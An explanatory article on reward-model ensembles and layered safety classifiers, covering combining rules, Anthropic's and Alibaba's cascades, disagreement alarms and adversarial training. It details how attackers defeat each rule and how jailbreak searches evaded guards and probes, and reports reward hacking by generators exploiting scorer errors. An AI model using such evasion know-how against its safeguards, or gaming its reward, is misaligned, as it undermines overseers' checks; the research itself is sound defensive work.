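Errors in the outside evidence can look like errors that the scorers share. If a standard underrates a response by one point, every accurate scorer appears to overrate it by one point. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the average error of an ensemble had a true variance of 0.625, but the estimate was 1.63 when the scores were compared with one noisy standard. Comparing them with two noisy standards reduced the estimate to 0.62. This worked only because the two standards' errors were independent of each other and of the scorers' errors.

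Real standards may not meet this condition. Afrin and Shihab compared how two reward models from different families ranked the same answers. The rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models must be a poor standard for open-ended text.

The same problem affects the measurement of real reward models. Four reward models from three families had an effective number of about 1.5 when their errors were measured against a fifth reward model. That figure is too low if the fifth model's errors are independent of the other four's, and too high if it shares their errors, because errors common to all five cancel out of the comparison.

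### Combining the scores, and how to beat each rule

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies these rules to four hypothetical responses, with four scorers and λ = 0.5.

| Response | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
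|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2 | 2.5, 1.5, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Excellent, but one scorer underrates it | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Worthless, but one scorer greatly overrates it | 0 | 16, 0, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 0 | −20.0 |
| Worthless, but all scorers overrate it | 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Taking the mean score selects the worthless response that one scorer overrated. The other two rules reject that response but select the one that all four scorers overrated. They also rank the excellent response below the sound one.

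When an ensemble averages its scores, an attacker only has to raise the total, and one large error can be enough. The gibberish described earlier outscored GPT-5's answers by 16 points on one reward model. In an ensemble of four on the same scale, the other three would have to score it more than 5.3 points below GPT-5's answer, on average, for its mean score to be lower. They might well do so, since the reward model that overrated the gibberish scored random tokens about 21 points below GPT-5's answers. Limiting each score to a fixed range limits how much one fooled scorer can raise the mean.

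When an ensemble uses its members' minimum score, an attacker has to fool every member at once to cause a false pass. But false blocks become easier, because lowering one member's score is enough to block a good response.

Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. This is harmless in a single scorer, but an ensemble member with a very low zero point would set the minimum every time, and the ensemble would behave like that one model. The researchers therefore added a term to the loss that pulls the two rewards in each training pair toward a sum of zero.

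**The uncertainty penalty.** Suppose all J scorers agree on a response and an attacker can raise only one of the scores, by x points. The mean rises by x/J, but the penalty, which is λ times the variance, rises by λx²(J − 1)/J². The attacker's largest possible gain is 1/(4λ(J − 1)), which is 0.17 points for four scorers and λ = 0.5. Raising the one score by more than 2.7 points pushes the combined score below its original value. An attacker who wants a false pass therefore has to raise all the scores together. An attacker who wants a false block can now get a good response rejected by making one scorer greatly overrate it.

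**Covariance weighting** uses calibration data to find the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error. It gives less weight to scorers that are noisy or nearly duplicate each other. Suppose three scorers are equally accurate, the first two have errors with a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent. The third then gets about 49% of the weight, compared with 33% under equal weighting. This is sensible on ordinary text, but it makes the third scorer a better target for an attacker, because an error of 3 points there raises the combined score by about 1.5 points instead of 1.

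**A weighted pool of language models.** Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine reward models with ordinary language models, which score a response by how likely they would be to write it. The name stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". The combined score is:

ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + … + ωₘsₘ − s₁

Each s is one model's score, and each ω is that model's weight. Model 1 is the generator, and the formula subtracts its score once because the candidates already come from it. A calibration step adjusts the weights to favor correct answers on a small set of labeled questions.

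In one test, four small language models scored up to 200 candidate answers to problems from GSM8K, with 200 problems for calibration. The table gives the average accuracy when each model generated the answers. The best-of-N column uses either one model's score or the sum of all four, whichever worked best.

| Generator | Unguided | Equal weights | Best-of-N | Calibrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
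| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibrated weights clearly outperformed equal weights for the three weaker generators. For the two weakest, calibration put most of the weight on Phi-3.5, so much of the benefit probably came from identifying the best scorer. When Phi-3.5 was the generator, calibration added nothing.

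Correlation limits this pool just as it limits a plain average. Wang and colleagues consider a case with two possible answers and equally good models. If each model alone is right 84% of the time, their formula gives an accuracy of 98% for four independent models but only 90% for four with a correlation of 0.5. An unlimited number of models with that correlation would reach 92%.

An attacker facing this pool would target the model with the largest weight. Calibration can also give a model a negative weight, as it did for Gemma-3 when Qwen2 was the generator. The combined score then rises when Gemma-3 assigns a response a low probability, so its term raises the score of strange text. Wang and colleagues didn't test the pool against an attacker, and weights fitted to ordinary candidates may not suit hostile ones.

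### What experiments with ensembles found

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for over-optimization in language models. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model as the standard of true quality and trained small ones on its preferences. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. The members differed only in random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

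Ensembles of 44-million-parameter models ended with about 30% higher true quality than single models in best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates. When the researchers mislabeled 25% of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters, the improvement was about 75%. Quality never fell as N grew with the minimum or the uncertainty penalty, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy. Going from three members to four helped noticeably, but a fifth usually made little difference.

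Ensembles were less effective in reinforcement learning, where the generator's weights change. Even the two cautious rules eliminated over-optimization only when the researchers also added a small penalty for moving away from the original generator. Without the penalty, they just reduced it.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of a model's and reached a less favorable conclusion. To find out how different the members of an ensemble need to be, they pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models at each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 candidates, they gave the top score to different candidates more than half the time.

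The researchers then built ensembles of five scorers, either from one pretraining run or from five separate runs. The table shows how often the selected summaries of Reddit posts beat unguided ones, for the largest of the three sizes and with the scores averaged.

| Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five reward models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five reward models from five pretraining runs | 90.0% |

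A larger reward model trained on the same preferences picked the winners, so it may share some of the ensemble's errors. A separate language model, prompted as a judge, also chose summaries from the ensembles with separate pretraining more often. But most developers can't afford to pretrain several models, and usually build the less effective ensembles, whose members share a pretrained model.

The choice of combining rule mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean was usually best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, although the more cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on the summaries. By contrast, Coste and colleagues found that with noisy labels, only the mean led to over-optimization. Their models were smaller and their searches much longer, which would make large individual errors more common and a cautious rule more useful.

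Ensembles failed when all their members gave high scores to the same superficial feature. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such failures after reinforcement learning. An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summarizers trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries and copied longer passages from the original post. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately had the same problems as the individual members. The members gave these responses similar scores even though the responses were unlike their training data, so a penalty for disagreement could not have caught the problem.

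*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* compares the rules on the same candidates. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 panels that can be formed from five reward models, from each model alone to all five together. A small generator wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems from GSM8K. Only about 3% of the answers were right, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. The table shows how many problems each rule solved with all five scorers available. CARE is a method meant to model the errors that scorers share.

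| Rule | Problems solved, out of a possible 44 |
|---|---|
| Best single scorer, chosen on other problems | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Covariance weighting | 13 |

No rule for combining scores clearly beat the plain mean, and a difference of one problem is too small to be meaningful. Using five scorers raised the share of problems solved by 2.8 percentage points over the average single scorer (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). There was stronger evidence that five scorers overrated the winning answer by less than one did. Even so, the best rules missed 31 of the 44 problems that had a correct answer among the candidates. The test used a single task and a very weak generator, so a larger test or a stronger generator might show differences between the rules.

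An ensemble of four also needs four scoring passes per response. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, aim to avoid this extra computation. They copy parts of a fine-tuned language model several times, train the result as a reward model in which the copies can specialize, and then merge the copies' weights into a single ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, the merged scorer generally led to better outputs than ensembles of four that used the mean, the minimum or the uncertainty penalty, though quality still declined after its peak. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the outputs, so errors common to all these models would not appear in the results.

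Using scorers from different model families doesn't guarantee safety either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four language models from different developers to judge solutions to GSM8K problems, with the average log-probability they gave to the word "yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with further training while the average score kept rising. The average doesn't show whether all four judges were fooled or whether one large error outweighed the rest. One of the four was also the model being trained, so the ensemble had at most three outside judges.

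### More scorers converge on the bias they share

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens as an ensemble of reward models grows. It treats each model as an independent draw from the same training process, for example a new run with a new seed. The system averages the n rewards and applies the exponential steering rule to whole responses with strength 1/λ, so a smaller λ means stronger steering.

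According to the theorem, as the number of scorers n grows, the true quality of the output approaches the quality the system would have if it used the training process's average reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many scorers. If the average reward equals true quality, the ensemble approaches the best possible result for that λ. If all the scorers tend to overrate the same kind of response, the ensemble approaches a system with exactly that bias.

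The proof has two parts. First, if two reward models give similar scores to the generator's responses, steering with either one leads to similar true quality. Second, the average of n independent rewards differs from the process's average by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. With rewards between −5 and 5 and λ = 1, the constant in the first part can be as large as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The theorem therefore gives a rate of improvement but is little help in estimating how many scorers a real system needs.

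Suppose a generator writes a direct answer half the time and a padded one the other half. The direct answer should get a reward of 1 and the padded one 0, but reward models trained by the same process give padding 2 extra points on average. With λ = 1, steering by the correct rewards would produce the padded answer 27% of the time. A large ensemble of these models produces it 73% of the time, worse than the unguided generator's 50%. A single reward model could do better if its own error happened to offset the bias. Adding more models from the same process removes that chance, and only a change in the training data or the underlying models can move the result toward 27%.

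## How much do layered safeguards add against an attacker who adapts?

A service that screens for harmful text can stack different safeguards instead of averaging several scores into one. It might use a prompt filter, a guard model and a probe, and withhold the response if any of them flags it. An attack then has to get past every layer. Stacking helps less the more often the layers miss the same attacks, and an attacker who knows the layers can search for attacks that all of them miss.

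### When two layers miss the same attack

Suppose one layer misses a share p₁ of attacks, another misses p₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that gets past both follows the formula given earlier for two models that accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, 1% get past both. A correlation of 0.3 between their misses adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 percentage points, for a total of 3.7%. The second layer then stops 63% of the attacks that the first one misses, compared with 90% if the misses were independent. The difference grows with retries. An attacker with 20 independent tries has a 53% chance of at least one success at 3.7% per try, compared with 18% at 1%.

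A low correlation between two layers' misses doesn't always mean that the layers complement each other. If one layer misses 74% of attacks and the other misses 3%, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.10, even when the weaker layer misses every attack that the stronger one misses and so adds no protection.

### What it means for layers to fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three questions that researchers often treat as one:

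- Which harmful requests can an attacker get past each layer, using a different prompt for each layer?
- Which individual prompts get past several layers?
- How often does an attack on the complete stack succeed?

The formula applies only to individual prompts that every layer checks. Suppose an attacker finds one wording of a request that passes a filter for strange text and another that passes a guard model. The request can get past each layer separately, but the stack still stops both wordings if the guard catches the first and the filter catches the second. The attacker needs a single wording that passes both layers, and attacking each layer separately doesn't show whether one exists.

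### A seven-layer experiment

Alotaibi and Ahmed answered all three questions for a stack of seven layers. They used Vicuna-7B as the main generator and repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat. They chose Vicuna because it has little safety training of its own, and measuring whether layers fail together requires some attacks to succeed. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

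The attacks targeted 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The attacker knew which layer was in place and optimized against it. One attack was a genetic search, which recombines the most promising candidate prompts. It evaluated about 720 candidates per request. The other attack used a language model to rewrite the request and evaluated about 24 candidates. Each attack ran three times with different random seeds, so every success rate in the table comes from 300 attempts on Vicuna. The last column gives the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered because a layer blocked them or Vicuna refused.

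| Layer | Success of genetic search | Success of rewriting attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for text the generator finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe on an early layer of the generator | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
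| Majority vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model, 8 billion parameters | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Only the guard greatly reduced the genetic search's success rate. The majority vote reduced it slightly, and the other five layers left it within the margin of error of the undefended rate.

With the guard in place, the genetic search succeeded 3% of the time and the rewriting attack 19%, although the rewriting attack tried only a thirtieth as many candidates. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the genetic search surrounds a request with sentences that the guard recognizes as an attempt to evade the rules, while the rewriting attack makes the request itself look harmless. The guard seems to have added little against the rewriting attack, since 81% of attempts failed with it and 78% failed with no safeguard, a difference within the margin of error. Alotaibi and Ahmed still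 consider the guard useful because of the 81% failure rate.

Unlike the guard, the system prompt did nothing against the genetic search but cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 22% to 7%. A developer who tested only with the genetic search would have kept the guard and discarded the system prompt, even though the system prompt worked best against the rewriting attack. However, the system prompt also made Vicuna refuse 39% of harmless requests.

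A language model graded the responses, and its errors could shift these rates slightly. One of the researchers checked 618 responses, mostly difficult cases, without seeing the model's grades, and judged 494 harmful, while the model had graded 402 as harmful. Using the human labels raised success rates under the genetic search by at most 6 percentage points per layer, too little to affect the gap between the guard and the rest.

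### A good probe that blocked nothing

The middle-layer probe blocked none of the 300 prompts from the genetic search, though it would have looked strong in an ordinary test. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording and separated the benchmark's harmful requests from its harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93.

A different threshold would not have fixed the probe. It blocks text that scores above −5.2, but the optimized prompts all scored −10.5 or lower. A threshold low enough to catch any of them would have blocked even more harmless requests than the 26% the probe already blocked. The early-layer probe had a more basic fault. It separated two collections of harmless text (AUC 0.87) better than it separated harmful requests from harmless ones (0.64), so it had largely learned to recognize topics or sources, like the probes in Fomin's experiments.

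On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe appeared to do better, blocking 48 of 100 prompts from the genetic search. But only one of those 48 requests had succeeded against the model without any safeguard. A safeguard can therefore have a high block rate while mostly stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

### Do the layers miss the same attacks?

To see which layers fail on the same prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from eight searches, one against each layer and one against Vicuna alone, and tested every layer on all 800. The two filters and the two probes each let at least 770 through and returned Vicuna's own response. Their failures were almost perfectly correlated, but only because they rarely intervened, so stacking layers like these adds almost no protection. The guard blocked 786 of the 800, but only one of the eight searches had optimized prompts against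 it.

Results from the separate attacks were less clear. Among the six layers other than the guard, correlations in which requests succeeded ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Part of this correlation arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others, not because the layers share a weakness. Even with no safeguard, two runs of the genetic search against Vicuna had an average correlation of 0.62. After adjusting for how easy each request was, the average correlation between layers fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The researchers conclude that a designer cannot use these correlations to choose which layers to combine.

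The rewriting attack led to the same conclusion. On Llama-2, the genetic search succeeded only about 15% of the time against the generator alone, too rarely for a stable estimate.

### Attacking the complete stack

A developer might try to predict the result for the complete stack by counting the requests that succeeded against every layer when each was tested separately. The table compares this prediction with the result of running the genetic search against the assembled layers.

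| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted success | Measured success | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |

The six weaker layers together provide some protection, but less than you would expect from the separate tests. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone.

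Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the prediction errors to interactions between the layers, but chance in the search may explain much of them. If two runs against Vicuna alone each succeeded on 74% of requests, and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on 67%. The prediction would therefore be 7 points too low even if neither layer had any effect, and it was 7 to 9 points too low for the four real pairs. Under either explanation, the developer has to attack the assembled stack to learn how secure it is.

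Interactions between layers clearly add to false refusals. When the seven layers were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer refused alone. Two of the layers change what the generator reads, and together they can make it refuse when neither would do so alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the predicted refusal rate was 90%, but the stack refused 99.5%. Vicuna alone refused 16% of these.

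Adding the other six layers to the guard reduced successful attacks from 9 to 7 out of 300 and raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. This comparison may understate how much the extra layers help, because it uses the attack that the guard handles well. The refusal prompt could have helped more against the rewriting attack.

With Llama-2, none of the 300 attack attempts on the seven-layer stack succeeded, compared with 1.3% against the guard alone and 14.7% against the bare generator. But the stack also refused every harmless request in both sets, so its blocking every attack is little evidence that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Even without safeguards, Llama-2 refused half of the harmless requests in the set of 100 and 88% in the set of 400.

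The experiment doesn't cover long conversations, larger generators or commercial systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite STACK, a study whose attacks defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages one after another.

### Disagreement as an alarm

An attack built against one classifier often leaves other classifiers' scores high, so a sudden gap between two scores may reveal it. Leong (2026) tested this idea in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, with a small safety classifier as the main scorer. A second classifier, which the attack did not target, scored the same text. An alarm went off if the two scores differed by more than they do on 95% of clean inputs.

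Leong used the main classifier's gradients to choose text to add to 100 harmful prompts, and the classifier scored 49 of the altered prompts as safe. The table shows how many of these the alarm caught.

| Second classifier | Attacks caught, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 46 |
| Either of these two | 48 |
| Either of these two or ShieldGemma | 48 |

Random text of the same length set off the Llama Guard alarm in only 6 of 49 cases, so the alarm responds to the optimization and not just to strange text. Text-Moderation, the best single choice, has the same type of architecture as the main classifier. The test therefore gives no support for choosing a different architecture, though four models are too few to show that architecture is irrelevant.

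The main drawback of these alarms is how often they flag harmless inputs. Each is designed to go off on about 5% of clean inputs, and two together go off on between 5% and 10%. In a service with 99,000 harmless prompts, that would be roughly 5,000 to 10,000 false alarms, too many to block automatically. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model, had a better balance in the same role. It rated 41 of the 49 attacks as harmful and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. It appears to judge the underlying request, which the added text rarely hides from it.

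Disagreement between two scorers cannot reveal an error that both make, and an attacker who has both models can search for such errors. Leong optimized text against two versions of one classifier at once, saved at different points in training. Both models rated the result as safe for 11 of 20 prompts (55%), but some of those prompts had scored as safe before the attack. Of the 13 that both models first rated as harmful, 6 (46%) got past both. The two models were closely related, which probably made the attack easier, but the search used an imperfect gradient, which may have made it weaker.

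An attack that also tries to keep the two scores close together can stall. Suppose it minimizes the main score plus λ times the squared gap, and the second classifier's score stays at 1. The minimum is then at a gap of 1/(2λ). At λ = 2 the gap is 0.25, so the main score stops at 0.75 and the main classifier still blocks the text. Leong observed this stall in many of the failed attacks. It stopped the attack on 14 of 20 prompts for one pair of models but on only 3 of 10 for another, and an attacker can avoid it by choosing a different objective. An alarm based on the gap is therefore useful mainly against attackers who don't know about the second model or can't optimize against it.

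The alarm also doesn't go off when both models correctly rate the text as harmful. In a trial with two general-purpose models, it went off for only 1 of 50 harmful prompts. This isn't a security failure, because the main scorer would block such prompts anyway. But the number of alarms doesn't measure the number of attacks.

A second scorer can also fail by returning no score. Some language models reason before they answer, and if the program limits their output too tightly, they run out of tokens before giving a score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three such models each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. To return valid scores half the time, OpenAI's o3 needed 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 for harmful prompts with optimized text added. A limit that works in routine tests could therefore fail under attack. Leong's program replaced each missing score with the maximum, so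 these models seemed to flag everything, whereas replacing it with zero would have let everything through.

### Cascades trade missed attacks for fewer false blocks

If any layer can block a response, the layers' false blocks accumulate. A cascade avoids this by having one scorer check all traffic and a stronger one review whatever the first flags, then blocking only if both flag the response. The table shows the effect for two scorers that each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 5% of harmless text.

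| Arrangement | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, correlation 0.3 | False blocks, independent errors | False blocks, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Either scorer can block | 1% | 3.7% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Cascade | 19% | 16.3% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

In a cascade, an attack needs to fool only one of the two stages, so the cascade misses more attacks than either scorer alone. Correlated errors, which weaken a stack, reduce the number of these extra misses. Designers compensate by letting the screening stage flag text generously, since a mistaken flag there adds some computation but doesn't block the user.

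### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the company's move from a stack of classifiers to a cascade. The original system used one classifier for prompts and another for responses, both trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. It cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased compute by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

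Some attacks in later testing linked a prompt and a response so that neither looked harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. To reduce compute, they then added a lighter screening stage, which in the final version is a probe on the generator's activations.

The table compares the four designs. Testers tried to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counts as serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

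| Design | Computing cost relative to the first | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

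The computational savings are large and well supported. In the cascade of two classifiers, the smaller one still accounted for about 77% of the computation because it ran on everything. Replacing it with a probe removes most of that computation. According to Anthropic, the final system uses about 1% as much computation as Claude Opus 4.

The evidence that the final design is also the most secure is weaker, because testers found so few serious attacks. At the rate found for the cascade of two classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7 serious attacks, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the rate for the oldest design, that chance would be about 12%. These figures treat attempts as independent, which they are not, but they show that a count of one is weak evidence of better security.

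An attack can exist even if testers don't find it. No tester in the bounty program got detailed answers to all eight questions past the cascade of two classifiers, but expert testers outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In 1,736 hours of testing, no one found such an attack on the final system.

Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the original published system to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured against the table's version of the old design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. The two intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

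### How the final cascade reaches a decision

The design is a cascade followed by a small ensemble. The probe scores every exchange during generation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's and refuses if the total is too high. Out of 100,000 exchanges, 50 end in a refusal.

Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's makes sense if the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did. But the exchanges were a fixed set, and attackers who adapt to the probe and classifier might find errors they share.

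An attacker who keeps the probe's score low enough never faces the classifier. Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's result is a reason not to rely on this, since optimized prompts lowered their probe's scores until it blocked nothing. However, their probe, on Vicuna, read a single layer and only the prompt, while Anthropic's reads activations from every layer and follows the response as well. Their attacker could also check each candidate prompt against the probe, whereas outsiders have no access to Claude's weights or the probe's score. Much of the protection from Anthropic's probe probably comes from keeping it private.

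Getting past the safeguards can also leave the attacker with a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising requests and answers on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. There may be other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### PGuard's two tiers

*PGuard*, from Alibaba, uses a similar arrangement. A small network screens every token using the generator's activations, and a separate guard model that reasons before giving a verdict reviews the responses that the network flags. Adding the guard model raised the average score on a benchmark of attack prompts from 95.16 to 96.72. All of the gain came from clearing false flags, because the guard model can't catch attacks that the network misses.

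The network flagged 0.215% of responses to ordinary instructions, and 0.056% were blocked after review. The second tier therefore read only about one response in 500 and cleared about three quarters of those it read. Real conversations would probably need more review. Versions of the network built for smaller generators flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of responses in a public collection of real conversations, close to the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalates.

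In tests of two versions of the screening network, screening alone slowed the generator's output by at most about 2.3%. Running a second large guard on all traffic could raise total computation to 2.7 times that of the generator alone. These results show that a cascade can add little computation and block little harmless text. They come from fixed benchmarks, so they don't show how well the screening network would withstand an attacker who optimized against it.

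### Anthropic's pause on new releases

These systems now have lower costs and refusal rates, but it is still unclear whether they are good enough for newer models. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

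In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific security incident prompted the training delay. The release pause does not imply that the classifiers have become less accurate, because a more capable generator can give an attacker more dangerous help each time a safeguard fails. A false-pass rate that was acceptable for one model may therefore be too high for the next.

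## Can a scorer be trained to resist attack?

Adding layers leaves each scorer's own errors in place, and capping rewards or selecting pessimistically only limits the damage they do. Adversarial training tries to remove the errors themselves. It repeats four steps:

1. Search for text that the scorer misjudges.
2. Give each example the correct label.
3. Retrain the scorer on these examples together with its original data.
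4. Test the new scorer on errors found by a different method, and start again if it fails.

Labeling adversarial examples is hard to automate because the scorer itself scores them incorrectly. Testing with a different search method matters because a scorer can learn to recognize one method's output without getting better at judging quality or harm.

### Finding errors through disagreement

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to supply the labels. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking language model by reinforcement learning. Each response earns the attacking model:

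target's score − λ × second model's score

This holds only if the target reward model scores the response above the average ordinary response to the same prompt. Responses below that average earn less. The researchers put both scores on a common scale and tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, a response scored 1 by the target and −2 by the second model earns 21. A response scored 3 and 2 earns −17, although the target prefers it. The large λ steers the search toward text that the second model rates very badly, rather than text that is simply good. In a test that used a larger reward model as the standard, giving the two scores equal weight cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

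Disagreement within the ensemble is a useful sign of a bad response only when it is extreme. It had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacking model's responses, where wide disagreement usually meant a bad response. This suggests that disagreement is better for finding training examples than for penalizing ordinary responses.

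Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large reward models. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the attacking response higher than an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. The last column shows a simpler attack, which trains a language model for too long on the target reward model's score.

| Reward model | Adv-RM, human raters | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Simpler attack, human raters |
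|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures come from 50 examples per method, so most have a standard error of 5 or 6 points. The 24% from Llama 405B is probably too low, because that judge belongs to the same model family as the reward model under attack and may share its errors.

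Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, the Llama-Nemotron model overrated long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model overrated text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly at best to the others, and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

The method partly explains the lack of transfer. When the researchers attacked the Skywork model and the largest Nemotron model, they used Llama-Nemotron as the second reward model, so they selected responses that Llama-Nemotron scored low. The result therefore doesn't show that large reward models share few errors. Adv-RM searches for errors that a second model would catch, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a bad response that all the reward models overrate.

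Researchers paired each attacking response with an ordinary response that scored above average, and labeled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the reward model's original training data and trained a new model from scratch. Adding more pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked.

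Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of ordinary comparisons, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. In reinforcement learning, a language model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before it began to exploit the new scorer. With two rounds, the whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. All the retrained reward models had 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining would fix the three large ones.

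### Finding errors with guided decoding

Guided decoding can also produce the training examples. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* steers a misaligned generator toward high scores to find responses that the reward model overrates, and steers a generator trained to give good answers toward low scores to find good responses that the reward model underrates. The choice of generator determines the correct label. At each position, the program considers only the five most likely tokens, which keeps the text readable.

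In one example, the reward model gave −1.2 to a refusal with scattered capital letters and 2.1 to an answer that explained how to attack a financial institution. Adv-RM searches only for responses that score too high, so it would not look for an underrated refusal like this one. Such errors matter in guided decoding because a system that ranks several responses may pass over a safe one.

The search scores unfinished text with a reward model built for complete responses, so these scores can be inaccurate. This makes the search less efficient but does little harm to the training data, because the method keeps a response only if its score, once complete, reverses the correct ranking.

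The method searches for variants of only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. Adding the variants increased the dataset by about 10%. On two datasets, accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% and from 68.8% to 67.0%. With 512 test examples per dataset, these drops amount to about three and nine examples, so they could be due to chance.

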